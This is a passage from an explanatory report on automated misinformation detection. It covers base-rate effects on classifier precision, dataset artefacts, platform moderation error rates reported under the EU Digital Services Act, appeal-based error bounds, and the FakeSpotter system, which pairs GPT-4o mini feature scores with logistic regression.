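The detector is equally good in every row, but when 0.01% of posts are false, it makes more than 500 wrong flags for each correct one. If one post in 71,429 were false, its precision would be about 0.03%.

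To reach a precision of even 50% when 0.01% of posts are false, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 10,500 true posts. The best linear classifier on ISOT's random split wrongly flagged about 0.6% of real articles, which would give a precision of under 2% at the same 0.01% rate. Confirming a false-alarm rate that low would also take a test set with tens of thousands of true posts, far more than most misinformation datasets contain.

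Test sets with equal classes hide this problem, even in research on rare classes. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on as few as five misinformation tweets. To enlarge that class, they added the unlabelled tweets most similar to the known misinformation, which improved F1. But their test sets had 40 tweets of each class in one experiment and 100 of each in the other, so the improved F1 is little evidence of precision in the stream they describe.

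### What the two faults do in use

A classifier that defaults to the majority class lets false posts through but still has high accuracy. The harm depends on which posts it misses. Science Feedback found that health claims made up 43% of the misleading posts, and the most common message was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases. On X, accounts that repeatedly post misinformation got about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with a similar following. A few missed posts can therefore account for much of the exposure, which is a reason to measure recall by views as well as by posts.

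Classifiers that rely on artefacts produce false alarms concentrated on particular people and topics. A classifier trained on TruthSeeker, where nearly all the tweets that mention Biden are false, would tend to flag accurate tweets about him. Such errors can also damage trust in accurate information. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) cites research on the "tainted truth effect", in which a warning on a true report makes people doubt legitimate sources.

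Artefacts also give writers a way to evade the classifier. In the small example from the beginning, the classifier gave "vaccines cause illness" a 69% probability of being false. Suppose it had also learned from newswire articles to give "said" and "Tuesday" weights of −2 each, and that both words are as rare as "cause". The post "Vaccines cause illness, officials said Tuesday" makes the same claim but would get only a 15% probability of being false. The added words lower the score directly and also shrink the values of the other words when the program normalises the vector.

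Validation data from the training source does not reveal either problem. Precision measured on it applies only to that collection's class proportions, and it has the same artefacts as the training data, which is why DistilBERT looked almost perfect on ISOT before it failed on new topics. It also contains no text by authors trying to get past the classifier.

Labels taken from past moderation can also cause a classifier to miss falsehoods. If a team counts a post as false only when moderators removed it, any kind of falsehood that moderators have always missed is labeled true. The classifier learns to label such posts true, and a test set labeled the same way counts those errors as correct.

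### How platforms use classifiers now

Some platforms let software act on misinformation without a human decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must send a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict a post. One European Commission record, *Statement of reason details*, describes a post restricted for misinformation after automated systems both detected the violation and made the decision. Another Commission record, worded almost identically, lists automation only for detection.

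Other classifiers work alongside people or act on something other than posts. Google says YouTube combines machine learning with human review, and that machine learning helps find videos similar to those already removed, even before anyone watches them. Microsoft uses classifiers in Bing to flag searches and prompts that could lead to misleading information. Bing may then withhold a generated answer or send the user to ordinary web search.

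Models also filter the posts that fact-checkers review. Science Feedback and its partners collected 3.3 million posts and used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to discard irrelevant ones before drawing the sample for fact-checkers. The model assessed relevance, not truth, but the fact-checkers could not recover relevant posts that it discarded by mistake.

None of these descriptions specifies whether the classifier is linear. Meta is moving towards larger models. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it announced that it would move content enforcement to large language models over the next few years and use less human review where automation is easy. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), Meta employees Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison write that automated systems already decide essentially every eligible item within a defined area of moderation, unless the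 law requires a human. People mostly check samples of those decisions.

Professional fact-checking, which could supply corrections and new labels, has shrunk. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*). It is testing the same system in 16 Latin American countries (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*). A comparison on Instagram found that the notes covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*).

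### Official error rates

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for July to December 2025. These figures cover all policies together, so none is an error rate for misinformation.

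The last column of the table is a calculation from the other three. If a share π of the items break the rules, and the system has recall r and precision p, then the misses and false alarms together must equal one minus the accuracy A:

$$\pi(1-r)+\pi r\,\frac{1-p}{p}=1-A$$

Solving for π gives the share of violating items in the data behind the figures, provided that all three describe the same items.

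| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3% to 11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 75% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | no possible value |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
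| YouTube (without ads) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |

YouTube's figures look like majority-class prediction. Its system has an accuracy of 98.92% and a recall of 0.15%, and a rule that flagged nothing would have the same accuracy to two decimal places. The low recall may reflect an unusual way of counting, because YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements, and Trujillo and colleagues question how to interpret the two recall figures. Facebook's system likewise has near-perfect accuracy but a recall of only 52%.

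TikTok's figures cannot describe an ordinary sample of uploads, since they would imply that 96% of the items were violations. Social Media Today reports TikTok's own account of the same period: automated systems handled 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and 97.6% of automated decisions were correct. These percentages match the reported recall and precision. TikTok's "recall" therefore seems to be the share of known violations that software handled, so a false video that nobody noticed would not lower it. Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from the same set of items, perhaps because some are averages over countries.

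Even the degree of automation in platforms' moderation is unclear. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statement of reasons as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it usually acted on the day a post appeared.

Meta also publishes its worldwide precision, the percentage of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and less than 0.1% of all content by mistake. With hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, an error rate just under 0.1% would still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. Error rates can also jump without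 any change in what people post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

Appeals offer a partial check on such figures. If a platform removes D posts and later reverses R of those removals on the original evidence, the number of wrongful removals F is at least

$$F\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)R$$

where ε is the share of reversals that did not really concede a mistake, such as restorations made out of goodwill. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform with a million removals, 47,000 reversals and a declared error limit of 3%. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were not genuine. Few people appeal, and those who do are not typical, but this only makes the true number of errors higher than the bound.

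Counting removals reversed on appeal could also help find artefacts. If a platform reversed 10% of its removals of posts naming one politician and 2% of comparable removals, it should check whether the classifier reacts to the name. A low reversal rate wouldn't rule this out, because people whose posts were wrongly flagged may not appeal.

In one quarter, TikTok removed 175 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million, a number equal to 4.8% of that quarter's removals. That percentage is not a valid bound under this method, because some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in earlier quarters. Agarwal and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act does not define "accuracy" or require platforms to declare a target in advance, so outsiders often have no standard to test the count against.

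### FakeSpotter, a current system with a linear final stage

FakeSpotter uses GPT-4o mini to score each text three times on 19 features, including emotional language, supporting references, internal contradictions and confusion of correlation with causation. It then uses logistic regression to turn the average scores into a risk from 0 to 100, with separate models for texts of up to 80 words and for longer ones.

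Spitale and Germani call the system "content-agnostic" because most of its features describe the way a text is argued rather than its topic. But one feature is GPT-4o mini's assessment of whether the text is false or misleading, so the system also draws on the model's knowledge of the topic. This feature has the third-largest weight for long texts.

The data consist of 764 texts, 395 of them false. Spitale and Germani collected most of these from social media and labelled them themselves, and the rest are FakeNewsNet articles that PolitiFact had checked. The two also developed the theory behind the features, so they may have been quicker to label a post false when it was emotional or badly argued. They acknowledge that they cannot measure any such bias, because no independent annotators labelled the same posts.

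The test used a random fifth of the same collection. The system wrongly flagged 21% of the true short texts and 23% of the true long ones, and it missed 21% of the false short texts and 19% of the false long ones. It was not tested on new topics, publishers or platforms, so the results cannot show whether the 19 features avoid artefacts better than words do.

The linear stage seems to help. The published results imply that the language model's direct judgement, with a cutoff of 50 out of 100, was right for about 108 of the 153 test texts (71%), while logistic regression on all the features was right for 121 (79%). Part of that gain may come from a better threshold, because the direct judgement flagged too few texts.

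The risk labels are based on the assumption that about half of all texts are false. In the test, 42 of the 48 texts with a score of at least 80 were false, which fits the system's label, "Very likely misinformation with high viral spread potential". A score that high was about 6.6 times as common among false texts as among true ones. If only 1% of posts were false, about 6% of the posts with this label would be false. At the ordinary threshold of 50, precision would be about 4%. A team could correct the scores for the lower share of false posts, but hardly any text would then score above 50.

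FakeSpotter's weights can be inspected directly, but they are not always easy to interpret. References that challenge a claim are more common in false texts, yet they have the most negative weight in the model for long texts. This feature overlaps heavily with others, such as manipulative language, and its weight reflects only what it adds to them. Spitale and Germani suggest that this added information reflects the careful criticism found in good journalism.

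The negative weights also suggest ways to evade the system. An author could give a false post real or invented references, or use a language model to rewrite it in a calmer tone. Spitale and Germani argue that a post without emotional and manipulative features would also persuade fewer people, but they did not test this. They withheld the full prompts and weights to make evasion harder, and discourage using the scores for consequential decisions without human oversight.

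### When a linear model is a reasonable choice

Linear classifiers need little computing power. Scoring a typical ISOT article takes about 190 multiplications and additions, whereas even the smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters. A small organisation can retrain a linear model every day on an ordinary computer and keep its data in-house. FakeSpotter loses most of this advantage, because it calls a commercial language model three times for each text and depends on that model staying the same.

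The weights also let a moderator see which words put a post over the threshold, and let a developer find a politician's name near the top of the list and remove it before deploying the classifier. This works for a few obvious artefacts, but not for a whole house style or for a linear probe, whose weights do not correspond to words.

The evidence best supports using such a classifier to decide which posts reviewers read first, where a mistake wastes a reviewer's time but does not silence anyone. When 1% of posts are false, reviewers who read everything the detector in the worked example flags will find one false post in every six, compared with one in 100 without it. At 0.01%, they will find one in about 530 instead of one in 10,000. That is still a large improvement, but they have to read about 50,000 posts to find 95 false ones, so most teams would read only the highest-scoring posts.

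Reviewers also need a random sample of the posts the classifier did not flag. In the 1% case, about one in 1,900 of these posts is false, so a sample of a few hundred will probably contain none. Estimating recall therefore requires reviewing many posts, but without sampling unflagged posts, a team will never learn about the kinds of falsehood its classifier always misses.

Linear classifiers are also suited to finding new copies of claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, because the words of the claim are then real evidence. A person still has to check the matches, since a post that quotes a claim to refute it uses most of the same words. Another good use for linear classifiers is testing datasets for artefacts, as the ISOT audit showed.

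The evidence does not support removing posts or labelling them false based on a linear classifier's score alone. When misinformation is rare, most of the classifier's flags would be wrong, and the errors could fall mainly on certain people or topics. Automatically demoting posts in a feed carries the same risk, and the errors are harder to correct because authors cannot appeal against a demotion they do not know about. Replacing the linear model with an encoder would not solve these problems, because any classifier's precision depends on the rate of false posts, and encoders also learn artefacts.
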